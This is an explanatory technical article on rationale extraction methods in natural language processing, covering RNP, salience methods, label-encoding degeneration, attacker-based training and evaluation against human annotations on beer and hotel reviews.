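# Do Rationale Extraction Methods Find Causal Evidence in Text or Surface Cues?

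## What rationale extraction is and what counts as the right evidence

Rationale extraction is a natural language processing technique in which a system that classifies a text also selects the part that supports the classification, called the rationale. A system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might return the label "positive" along with a single sentence of praise. The aim is to give people something they can check. A neural network that only labels a document doesn't show how it reached that label, which makes the label hard to trust or dispute in fields like medicine and law.

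The check is useful only if the system has selected the right words. Some words are causal evidence, meaning that their content determines the correct label and changing them would change it. Others are surface cues, which predict the label in a particular dataset without determining it. Both kinds can look convincing when highlighted.

Much of the research uses beer reviews, which show the difference well. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected 1.59 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Its users score each beer separately for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression, and add a few lines of free text. One reviewer of a Californian ale gave it 4 for look and 4.5 each for smell and feel. The text opens with "Dark brown with a light tan head", then describes an "excellent aroma of dark fruit" and a "medium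 thick body with low carbonation". Later papers call these three aspects appearance, aroma and palate.

Suppose a system has to predict a beer's appearance score and show its evidence. A person would point to the dark brown colour and the tan head. The sentence praising the aroma is only a surface cue for appearance. It helps predict the score because beers that do well on one aspect tend to do well on the others, but it isn't evidence about how the beer looks. The average correlation between two aspects in this dataset is 0.64.

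### How RNP selects a rationale

Most rationale extraction methods are based on a design that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (RNP). One neural network, the extractor (the "generator" in their paper), selects words from the text, and a second, the predictor (their "encoder"), predicts a label from the selected words. The procedure works as follows for a beer review and its appearance score.

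1. The extractor processes the whole review, X, and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. A random draw from those probabilities yields a mask M, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per word.
3. Multiplying the text by the mask word by word gives the rationale, Z = M ⊙ X. Words with a one stay in; words with a zero become blanks.
4. The predictor receives Z and nothing else, and outputs a predicted score.
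5. Training compares the prediction with the reviewer's actual score and adjusts both networks to shrink the error.

The training data contain reviews and scores but no highlighted passages, so the extractor can learn about evidence only from how well the predictor predicts the scores.

Later papers state the goal of this training as a criterion called maximum mutual information (MMI). Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write it in this form:

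maximise I(Y; Z) over M, subject to Z = M ⊙ X and M ∈ S

Here Y is the label and S is the set of masks that are short and unbroken enough to be acceptable. The mutual information between the label and the rationale Z is I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label before reading the text minus the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. If half the reviews are positive and half negative, H(Y) is 1 bit. A rationale that points to the correct label nine times in ten, for both classes, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so I(Y; Z) is about 0.53 bits.

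The dataset fixes H(Y), so maximising the mutual information is equivalent to minimising H(Y|Z). In practice, the two networks minimise the cross-entropy between the true label and the predictor's output, a standard loss that grows when the predictor assigns low probability to the correct answer. The 2016 system predicted scores on a continuous scale and used squared error instead, but later work mostly classifies the reviews as positive or negative. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) explains that if both networks are flexible enough, the best possible result of joint training is also the best mask under MMI. Actual training can stop well short of that optimum.

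Without a further constraint the extractor could select the entire review. RNP therefore adds a penalty for length and a penalty for fragmentation. In the version now in common use, which Chang and colleagues helped to establish, the penalty is

Ω(M) = λ₁ · | ‖M‖₁ / l − s | + λ₂ · Σ | mₜ − mₜ₋₁ |

‖M‖₁ is the number of selected words and l is the length of the text, so their ratio is the selected share, or sparsity. The first term grows as this share departs from the target s, which the researcher sets. In the second term, mₜ is the mask digit for word t, and the sum, which runs from the second word to the last, counts how often the mask switches between selecting and skipping. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty matters. In a review of 100 words with a target of 10 per cent, one run of ten words in the middle has no length penalty and a fragmentation count of 2, since the mask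 switches on once and off once. Ten scattered words also meet the length target but have a fragmentation count of 20. The penalties therefore favour short phrases, regardless of what the phrases are about.

*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still builds on this design, with an extractor, a predictor that receives the masked text M ⊙ X, and a target length for the rationale.

RNP's first results were impressive, with 96 per cent of the words it selected for appearance lying in sentences about appearance. But Lei and colleagues had seen that the correlation between aspects could confuse the model, so they weakened this most obvious surface cue before training by choosing subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the scores for different aspects diverged.

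### Salience methods start from a finished model

RNP builds selection into the classifier, whereas salience methods score the importance of each input word after training, without changing the classifier. Bastings and Filippova (2020) sort these salience methods into three families in *The elephant in the interpretability room*.

Occlusion is the easiest to picture. Blank out one word, run the model again, and record how far the output falls:

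importance of word i = f(x) − f(x with word i blanked)

where f(x) is the model's output for the class in question. If a classifier gives "positive appearance" a score of 0.9 for a full review and 0.6 once the word "brilliant" is gone, that word's importance is 0.3. A text of n words needs n + 1 runs.

Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation, instead of deleting the word. Some multiply the result by the representation. A well-trained model can have gradients close to zero even at words that matter, so one variant, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one. Propagation methods start with the output score and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, until every input word has a share.

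An extractor cleanly separates selected from unselected text, but the predictor has to work from a fragment, and accuracy often suffers. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) put RNP's error on beer reviews at 38 per cent above that of a comparable model with access to the full text. Salience methods don't reduce accuracy, but their scores are harder to interpret. As Bastings and Filippova point out, blanking a word produces a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange and not because the word was important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such scoring methods, adds that most of them, including all that rely on gradients, measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. Reading the scores as causal effects requires further assumptions about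 how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. Even a true causal effect of this kind would be an effect on the model's prediction, not on the label.

The approaches overlap. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) obtain passage-length rationales without training an extractor. They search for a mask that hides as much of the text as possible while keeping an already trained classifier's output high.

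### What the mask guarantees

RNP's main attraction is that unselected text cannot reach the predictor directly. If the extractor passes on only "Dark brown with a light tan head", the predictor has no access to the sentence about aroma. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this the certification of exclusion. Attention weights, an older way of highlighting words, do not provide it, because a word with a low weight can still have a large effect on the output.

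The guarantee covers only the predictor. The extractor processes the whole review, including the part about aroma, and its choice of words can carry information that the words themselves do not. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case. An ordinary classifier first labels the full text. The extractor then selects the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, so the predictor can recover the label by counting words. This system is as accurate as the hidden classifier, but its rationales explain nothing about how the label was chosen. A reader would not always notice the problem, because the extractor could instead select the three most positive words for a positive label and the three most negative words for a negative one.

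Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of this in trained systems. They trained a separate network to recover the system's decision from RNP's masks alone, using the pattern of ones and zeros without the words. It succeeded 69 per cent of the time on film reviews with two classes, where guessing gives 50, and 41 per cent of the time on news stories with four topics, where guessing gives 25. The masks therefore contained information about the decision, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove RNP's predictor used it.

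Even if there is no hidden code and the predictor works from the meaning of the selected words, the rationale may not be the cause of the label. For example, the extractor might select a sentence praising a beer's taste, and the predictor might infer from it that the beer looks good. The sentence produced the prediction, but it has no effect on whether the beer looks good. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, draw these relations as a causal graph. An arrow runs to the appearance label from the comments on appearance, but not from the comments on taste. The taste comments and the appearance label are connected only through a common cause such as the brewery, because a reputable brewery tends to make beer that both looks and tastes good.

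The graph is slightly idealised because it treats the label as something an annotator assigns after reading the comments. On BeerAdvocate, the same drinker wrote the review and chose the star ratings, so both depend on the beer itself. The causal claim is easier to defend if it is about what a reader should infer from the review. Changing the comments on appearance from praise to complaint changes the appearance score a reader should infer, while making the same change to the comments on taste does not.

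### Three questions about a rationale

A highlighted passage can thus be right or wrong in three separate ways.

- **Plausibility:** does it match what people mark as evidence?
- **Faithfulness:** does it match what the model used to reach its prediction?
- **Causal evidence:** does its content determine the correct label?

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* where the answers differ. A reviewer describes a beer as murky, semi-opaque honey in colour, with a low head. RNP correctly predicts the positive appearance label, but the rationale it selects is a single full stop. They chose this example for its clarity, and their explanation is that the two networks learned a shared code in which the extractor includes a full stop when the review is positive and omits it when the review is negative, and the predictor uses its presence as the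 sign of a positive review.

Highlighting the full stop is faithful to this model because the predictor used it, and anyone who wants to know why the model predicted "positive" should be told so. But the full stop is not causal evidence, since deleting it changes neither the look of the beer nor the score a reader should infer from the review. A tool that highlighted "semi-opaque honey" instead would please a human judge and identify text that bears on the label, but it would misrepresent how this model made its prediction, and a developer who relied on it would never find the fault.

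Researchers have not always kept these aims apart. Lei and colleagues offered their rationales as justifications for a network's predictions, which suggests they were aiming for faithfulness. The 2024 and 2025 papers by Liu's group describe the same design as "data-centric", meant to explain how a text relates to its label and not how a particular model behaves. When a model relies on a surface cue, no single highlight can serve both purposes. Research on feature importance has the same split. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither aim is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. This seems correct, since a bank auditing its credit model needs to know what the model uses, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease has little interest in how one classifier behaves.

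Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can cause harm. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since the judge trusts the forecast for a false reason. Human approval of the explanation cannot detect the problem because, as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) note in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, agreement with people does not establish that the model relied on the passage.

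Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to state which property they are evaluating. This is just as important when causal evidence is one of the properties, because a good result on one does not establish the others. Comparing an extractor's rationales with annotators' measures plausibility. Removing words and recording the model's output measures faithfulness, though imperfectly. Testing for causal evidence requires knowing or finding out whether the correct label would change if the words changed, which the model's output cannot show.

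## How an extractor comes to select a surface cue

Extractors come to select surface cues in two ways. Sometimes the training data already contain a cue that predicts the label, and MMI rewards the extractor for selecting any predictive text. In other cases, the extractor's selections create a link between the label and text that was originally unrelated to it. Cleaning the data helps against the first kind of cue, but the second can appear even in clean data.

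### Cues that the data supply

Chang and colleagues constructed a small example in which a cause of the label, an effect of it and a mere bystander all predict it equally well. A text has three parts, X₁, X₂ and X₃. Each part is either 0 or 1, and so is the label Y. X₁ is the causal evidence. It equals 1 half of the time, and the label follows it with some noise:

P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 1) = P(Y = 0 | X₁ = 0) = 0.9

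X₂ is an effect of the label, and follows it with the same amount of noise:

P(X₂ = 1 | Y = 1) = P(X₂ = 0 | Y = 0) = 0.9

An extractor needs the reverse, the probability of the label given X₂, which Bayes' rule supplies. The two labels are equally common, because X₁ is balanced and its noise is symmetrical, so

P(Y = 1 | X₂ = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

X₃ has no direct link with the label. It copies X₁ and X₂ when they agree, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability when they differ. Suppose that Y is 1. Then X₁ and X₂ each equal 1 with probability 0.9, independently of one another. Both are 1 with probability 0.81, they differ with probability 0.18, and both are 0 with probability 0.01. This gives

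P(X₃ = 1 | Y = 1) = 0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9

The calculation for Y = 0 is symmetric, and applying Bayes' rule again gives a P(Y = 1 | X₃ = 1) that is also 0.9.

Each part therefore carries the same 0.53 bits of information about the label. If the mask can keep only one part, MMI scores all three equally and doesn't favor X₁.

Chang and colleagues stop at this tie, but on their numbers, an extractor that can select two parts would do best under MMI by selecting the cause together with a surface cue. X₁ and X₂ agree 82 per cent of the time, and when they agree they match the label almost 99 per cent of the time. Together they carry 0.74 bits of information about the label, against 0.61 for either pair that includes X₃.

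In a beer review, the three parts are sentences. Chang and colleagues use a review that gives a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer, a positive score for smell. X₁ is the sentence about smell, which mentions "tons of earthy aromas, grass and some lemon peel". X₂ is the overall verdict, "nice and crisp with good drinkability", which depends partly on how the beer smelled. X₃ is about palate rather than smell, but the two are correlated, and in this review the sentence begins "similar to the aroma".

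Real sentences will rarely predict the smell score equally well, and the better predictor need not be the sentence about smell. The smell sentence in this review also praises the beer's barnyard funk. An extractor has to learn that this is a compliment to a gueuze, whereas "nice and crisp" is a compliment to almost any beer. If the overall verdict predicts the smell score slightly better, MMI favours the verdict. Breaking a tie in favour of X₁ requires information from outside this one set of statistics, such as a second group of reviews with different proportions, the solution Chang and colleagues develop.

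Published results for RNP give a rough idea of how much this correlation matters. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan and Yu, 2025) lists its scores on the original beer reviews, and Liu and colleagues (2025) report scores on the less correlated subsets that Lei and colleagues chose. Both use F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the selected words overlap more with the words people marked as evidence. With about 10 per cent of the text selected, RNP's F1 was 24 on the original reviews and 49 on the less correlated subsets for appearance, 38 and 64 for aroma, and 24 and 59 for palate. The figures come from different implementations, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of correlation, but RNP scores higher on the less correlated subsets for all three aspects, including when it selects 20 or 30 per cent of the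 text.

### Cues that the extractor creates

The full stop that RNP selected for the murky beer is a cue of this kind. Nearly every review contains one, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. Liu and colleagues call any text T trivial if it has this property, written P(Y | T) = P(Y), where Y is the label.

However, the predictor learns only from the text that the extractor g selects, so it learns P(Y | Z, g) rather than P(Y | Z). Text that is independent of the label in the dataset can be strongly associated with the label in g's selections.

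An extractor's choices are close to random at the start of training. Given 100 positive and 100 negative reviews that all contain full stops, it might happen to select the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Since 60 per cent of the rationales with a full stop are then positive, the predictor shifts slightly towards "positive" whenever it receives one. The extractor processes the whole text, so it can tell the reviews apart, and it can now reduce the error by selecting more full stops in positive reviews and fewer in negative ones. After enough rounds the split might be 95 to 5. Whether the full stop is selected then predicts the label with 95 per cent accuracy, even though every review contains one.

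Liu and colleagues trace the problem to earlier work that treated selected rationale-label pairs as if they were samples from the dataset. The MMI formula doesn't prevent the problem. When the mask can depend on the entire review, the extractor can select a full stop only in positive reviews. The full stop then has high mutual information with the label, just as a sentence about aroma does.

A code of this kind can even be the best possible solution to the training problem. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) for systems that train a selector and a predictor together and penalize each selected input feature. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimum selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and conveys the label to the predictor through its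 choice of feature, as in the word-counting system that Zheng and colleagues described.

The effect also appears in images of handwritten digits, where a method called L2X selected a single pixel from each image and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. One pixel cannot show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but its position can encode the answer if the selector and predictor use a different position for each of the ten digits. RNP aims for a target number of words rather than the fewest possible, so its best selection can be longer than one word, with filler making up the rest of the target length.

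### The random-fragment experiment

The extractor can drift towards useless text only if the predictor first rewards it for selecting such text. Liu and colleagues used the aroma reviews to test whether this can happen. They trained the extractor without prediction accuracy, using only the penalties for length and fragmentation, so that it selected a random 10 per cent of each review. They then trained a predictor on these fragments.

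The predictor trained on random fragments of the reviews reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data, close to that of a classifier trained on the full reviews, but it generalised poorly to validation reviews not used in training. Liu and colleagues also gave the fragments to the full-text classifier, which labelled about 58 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They concluded that the fragments contained very little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to treat trivial patterns as evidence. They ran the same comparison for appearance and palate.

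The 58 per cent may understate what the fragments contain. The full-text classifier had trained on reviews averaging 144 words, and here it received about 14 words with the rest blanked out, so it could misread a fragment simply because the input was unfamiliar. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from largely the same group, acknowledges in another setting that a model trained on full texts tends to predict badly from excerpts because the two kinds of input differ.

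Jethani and colleagues offer a fairer test, called EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on inputs from which they have randomly deleted each feature with probability 0.5. The evaluator learns to handle missing features, but it has no code to learn because the deletions are unrelated to the label. On the single pixels that L2X selected, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Retraining an evaluator on the extractor's own selections would not be a valid check, because the evaluator could learn the code.

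Liu and colleagues did not use such an evaluator on their random fragments, and one trained on half-empty reviews might still do poorly on reviews that were nine-tenths empty. But their predictor is a partial substitute, because it had trained on random fragments and still did poorly on new reviews. Unfamiliar input may therefore have lowered the full-text classifier's score of 58 per cent somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 58 and 95 per cent.

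The poor validation result also suggests that the predictor had memorised accidental features of its roughly 30,000 training reviews. If an extractor had learned to select full stops only in positive reviews, it would have done the same in new reviews, and the predictor would have remained accurate. The experiment is good evidence that a predictor can reward an extractor for worthless selections, but it doesn't cover the later stage, when the two networks turn such selections into a rule that works on new text.

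### Degeneration

That later stage is called degeneration. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) defines it as a rationale that encodes the label in trivial information, such as punctuation or position, instead of containing words that explain it. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a minimal example, in which the extractor selects one comma from every text of one class and one full stop from every text of the other.

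When an extractor selects only a surface cue, all the real evidence remains in the unselected text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network, which is trained to predict the label from the words the extractor left behind. The extractor is trained to make this prediction as difficult as possible, which penalizes it for leaving evidence unselected.

The paper's example from a trained system is less clear-cut than the comma. On short reviews about appearance alone, RNP tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". The paper suggests that the extractor had divided the colours into two groups, one to signal each label. But colour is part of a beer's appearance, and some colours may genuinely count for or against it. The better evidence is that RNP's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 for a model with access to the whole text. With the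 third network added, the system selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing" where RNP had selected "dark-brown/black color", and accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a plainer example in *FR*. A reviewer complains that "stale cereal grains dominate" the smell of a beer. RNP correctly predicts a negative aroma label but selects only a hyphen as its rationale.

They also measured the effect of starting joint training with a code already in place. They first taught the extractor to select the first word of a review if the palate label was positive and to skip it if the label was negative. They stopped this preparation at different points to vary how often the code matched the label, then trained both networks as usual. They compared RNP with their own method, FR, in which the extractor and the predictor share the encoder, the part of the network that turns words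 into numerical representations.

| How often the code matched the label at the start | RNP accuracy (%) | RNP F1 | FR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 90.0 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| 62–63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 59.6 |
| 66–67% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 63.4 |
| 71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 58.1 |
| 76% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 51.0 |

RNP's rationales collapsed once the code was right about 71 per cent of the time, but its predictions stayed almost as accurate as before, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. These results show that ordinary training fails to remove a code that is already fairly reliable, and that the code works on test data. Because the starting point was artificial, the figures can't be used to estimate how often RNP develops a code unaided.

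Extractors seem to select surface cues partly because the predictor learns faster and adapts to poor selections before the extractor can improve them. In the FR paper, RNP's rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the extractor's. Sharing an encoder forces the extractor and predictor to learn at the same pace.

Testing a predictor on full texts is another way to look for the problem. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues trained RNP on hotel reviews with separate labels for location, service and cleanliness. The cleanliness predictor was accurate on its own rationales but labelled every full review negative. The service predictor recognised only 1 per cent of the positive reviews.

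Here too the input was unfamiliar, this time because it was longer than anything in training. But the location predictor still performed fairly well, correctly classifying 66 per cent of the positive reviews. The paper's own method, DAR, also worked in most cases, although the predictor tested had never been trained on a full review. DAR adds a second predictor, trained beforehand on full texts and then frozen, and requires the extractor to choose rationales that this predictor can classify too. Since the frozen predictor never adapts to the extractor, training can't produce a private code between the two.

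### Degeneration in pretrained language models

Most of these systems use a GRU, a small recurrent network that processes a text word by word. Rationales were worse with BERT, a language model, even though it has already learned a great deal about English from other text. In the 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues, RNP with BERT predicted appearance labels with 92.1 per cent accuracy, but the F1 of its rationales was only 20.5. Yuan and Yu compared five methods on the aroma reviews, and the four with scores for both networks all had a lower F1 with BERT than with even a single-layer GRU. RNP's F1 fell from 41.8 to 32.0.

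Yuan and Yu also counted outright failures. A test review counts as a failure if the prediction is correct, the rationale includes no more than a fifth of the words that people marked, and a large share of the selected words are punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. RNP with BERT failed on 48 per cent of the reviews when "a large share" meant at least 30 per cent, and on 12 per cent when it meant at least half. The stricter threshold is more informative because ordinary sentences are full of such words. RNP failed much less often with a GRU.

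Each of BERT's 12 layers mixes information from the surrounding words into every word's representation. Yuan and Yu argue that by the last layer the representations have become so similar that it is hard for an extractor to tell a word of praise from the comma next to it. They measured the total variance among the representations of the words in a sentence and found that it dropped sharply in the final layer of BERT and of two related models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa.

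Their method, PLMR, therefore makes the selection partway through the model. The first seven layers act as the extractor and discard irrelevant words in stages, and the remaining five act as the predictor. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text. With 10 per cent of the text selected, F1 rose from 25.2 with RNP to 56.8 with PLMR for appearance, from 32.0 to 64.0 for aroma and from 29.7 to 50.2 for palate.

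Most of the improvement remained when Yuan and Yu removed the full-text training, with scores of 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1. Selecting before or after the seventh layer made the rationales worse. Both results support the idea that similar representations are part of the problem. But the problem can be overcome, because DAR kept BERT as its extractor and still reached an F1 of 72.8 for appearance, though on the cleaned reviews and with a larger share of the text selected. The 2023 paper suggests a different cause, that a powerful predictor can detect and exploit very small irregularities in the rationales. The two explanations are compatible, because an extractor that can't distinguish words well will select uninformative words early in training, and a strong predictor will learn to rely on them.

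Yuan and Yu also argue, on weaker evidence, that BERT strengthens the correlations between aspects. They trained a GRU classifier and a BERT classifier to be equally good at predicting appearance, then tested both on aroma and palate, where BERT did better. In their example, the reviewer likes a beer's look but dislikes its smell and feel. BERT labels all three correctly, while the GRU labels all three positive. A model that relied on the correlation between aspects would have made the GRU's mistake, so BERT's success seems more likely to come from being better at recognizing praise and complaint in general.

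### Training against an attacker

In 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed A2I ("attack to inspection and instruction"), a method that both tests for codes and discourages them. It adds a third network, the attacker, which also selects words from the review, but to make the predictor give the wrong answer.

Suppose the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. Negative reviews also contain full stops, so the attacker can flip the prediction by selecting one from a negative review. If the predictor relies on praise for the aroma instead, the attack is harder, because a negative review may contain no such praise. Easy success for the attacker is therefore a sign that the predictor relies on something found in reviews of both classes.

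The remedy is to train the predictor to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects. With two classes, training alternates between two steps, where CE stands for cross-entropy:

1. The attacker minimises CE(1 − Y, prediction from the attacker's text), which pushes the prediction towards the wrong label.
2. The extractor and the predictor minimise CE(Y, prediction from the rationale), as in RNP. The predictor alone also minimises CE([0.5, 0.5], prediction from the attacker's text).

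With more than two classes, the attacker targets a randomly chosen wrong class, and the predictor learns to assign equal probability to all classes.

An obvious objection is that many reviews are mixed. A negative review may contain a sincere compliment, which the attacker could select, and the predictor would then learn to ignore real evidence. Liu and colleagues answer with a calculation. Let P₁ be the probability that a positive review contains a certain compliment, and P₂ the probability that a negative one does. The extractor presents the compliment from positive reviews with a target of 1, and the attacker presents it from negative reviews with a target of 0.5. The predictor's confidence that the compliment means "positive" settles at the weighted average:

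confidence = (P₁ + 0.5 × P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

This value is never below 0.75 as long as the compliment is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the extractor still selects real evidence after training.

The same formula applies to a full stop. If every review has one, P₁ and P₂ are both 1 and the confidence is exactly 0.75, so the predictor would still lean towards "positive". A compliment found in 90 per cent of positive reviews and 10 per cent of negative ones gives a confidence of 0.95, and therefore a smaller error. Both could have reached a confidence of 1 without the attacker, so adding it makes training favour text that is rare in the opposite class.

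Liu and colleagues called the attacker's success rate against plain RNP "remarkably high". With the remedy, it was around 50 per cent on all three beer aspects, about what a predictor would produce by guessing. The high rate against RNP does not prove that there was a punctuation code, because the attacker might have found real complaints in positive reviews, including complaints about another aspect. The drop to 50 per cent is close to what the predictor was trained for, so whether the rationales improved is a more independent test of the remedy.

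They improved in every setting. The table shows the F1 of RNP without and with A2I on the cleaned beer reviews, for three proportions of selected text.

| Aspect | About 10% selected | About 20% selected | About 30% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 48.8 → 57.8 | 72.1 → 76.2 | 65.7 → 73.3 |
| Aroma | 63.7 → 66.6 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 52.0 → 57.0 |
| Palate | 58.7 → 62.0 | 58.8 → 59.7 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

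The average gain is 4.4 points. On hotel reviews, F1 rose by 4.6 points for location, 13.6 for service and 4.8 for cleanliness. A2I also improved FR in the same twelve settings, though usually by less, which suggests that FR's shared encoder had not entirely removed the problem. Some of the resulting scores are comparable to those of a Llama language model that Liu and colleagues prompted for rationales.

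All the text experiments used a single random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the other chance elements of training. Liu and colleagues argue that luck is unlikely to explain a consistent gain across twelve settings. That is reasonable for the overall direction, although the settings are not independent, since nine of them come from three sets of reviews. The argument gives little support to individual figures, such as the 0.9-point gain on palate, which could easily vanish with another seed.

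Even the largest gain depends on the baseline. The RNP score for hotel service, 33.5, comes from the FR paper, but the 2023 paper lists an earlier published result of 39.1 for RNP with the same share of text selected, which would reduce the gain from 13.6 points to 8.0. Liu and colleagues did use five seeds for two additional tasks, in which the system selects parts of a graph instead of words, because training was less stable on them. On one task, A2I raised RNP's average F1 from 36.4 to 40.0, with a standard deviation of 3.8 for RNP alone. On the other, it raised the average from 43.2 to 44.6, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

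## Comparing extracted text with human annotations

The F1 scores in the previous section all measure how closely an extractor's selection matches passages that people marked by hand. This is the standard test of a rationale, and what it measures depends on the annotators' instructions. In the most widely used dataset, annotators were not asked why a reviewer gave a particular score.

### Who marked what

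McAuley and colleagues had people label each of the 9,245 sentences in 1,000 BeerAdvocate reviews with the single aspect of the beer it discusses, or as ambiguous. They first used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but these workers' labels matched those of the paper's first author, a beer expert, only about 30 per cent of the time.

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

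κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The Mechanical Turk labels had a kappa of 0.11, which implies chance alone would have produced about 21 per cent agreement. McAuley and colleagues then hired two people who could answer simple questions about beer. Both labelled all 1,000 reviews independently, and their kappa was 0.93.

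Lei and colleagues used these labels to test rationales. They counted a selected word as correct if it was in a sentence about the aspect they were predicting.

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, collected finer annotations by asking people to mark individual words as rationales. They did this in 200 reviews for each of three beer aspects, and did the same for the location, cleanliness and service of hotels on TripAdvisor. People marked an average of 21 of 125 words for a beer's look and 13 of 157 for a hotel's location. Bao and colleagues warn that such rationales are subjective and often vary between annotators.

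The annotated beer reviews are also overwhelmingly positive. In the version that Liu and colleagues used in 2025, 923 of the reviews annotated for appearance are positive and 13 are negative. Aroma has 848 positive and 29 negative reviews, and palate has 785 and 20. Their F1 scores for beer therefore measure almost entirely how well an extractor does on positive reviews. If an extractor selected only a hyphen from every negative review, as RNP did for the beer that smelled of stale cereal, its score would barely drop. The hotel annotations are split evenly between positive and negative reviews.

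DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark covers a wider range of tasks. Annotators marked phrases of any length in Movie Reviews and single words in e-SNLI, while most of the other datasets have sentence-level marks. The table gives the average text length in tokens (words and punctuation marks) and two measures of agreement between people: kappa, and the F1 of one person's marks against a reference set.

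| Dataset | Task | Length | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Judge whether a medical trial found that a treatment changed an outcome | 4,761 | – | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Classify a review as positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | Decide whether sources support or refute a claim | 327 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
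| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question is correct | 303 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Doctors marked the evidence in Evidence Inference, and DeYoung and colleagues did not collect a second set of marks to compare with theirs.

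Some of these figures overstate human agreement because BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes their own marks. Movie Reviews had two annotators, with an average recall of 0.99 and precision of 0.69 against the vote. These scores are what we would expect if the vote kept only words that both people had marked. If so, the overlap between the two people was closer to 0.69 than to 0.80. There is little reason to expect an extractor to agree with people more closely than they agree with one another, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

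### Measuring the overlap

Let A be the set of tokens that annotators marked in a text, and S the set that the extractor selected. The usual measures are:

- **Precision** = |A ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the selected tokens that annotators also marked.
- **Recall** = |A ∩ S| / |A|, the share of the marked tokens that the extractor found.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- **Intersection over union (IOU)** = |A ∩ S| / |A ∪ S|, the shared tokens as a fraction of all tokens in either set.

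Suppose annotators marked 18 tokens and the extractor selected 10, including 7 that the annotators had marked. Precision is 7/10 = 0.70 and recall is 7/18 = 0.39, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The two sets together contain 18 + 10 − 7 = 21 different tokens, so IOU is 7/21 = 0.33.

On a single text, F1 and IOU always rank two selections in the same order, because IOU = F1 / (2 − F1). DeYoung and colleagues instead count a selected phrase as a match if its IOU with a marked phrase is above 0.5, then calculate F1 from the number of matches. If the 10 tokens and the 18 tokens were each one phrase, the selection would not count as a match. On Movie Reviews, RNP had a token-level F1 of 0.32 but a phrase-level F1 of 0.01, presumably because it selected scattered fragments of the marked phrases.

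For salience methods, DeYoung and colleagues gradually lower the score a token needs to be selected, plot precision against recall, and report the area under the curve.

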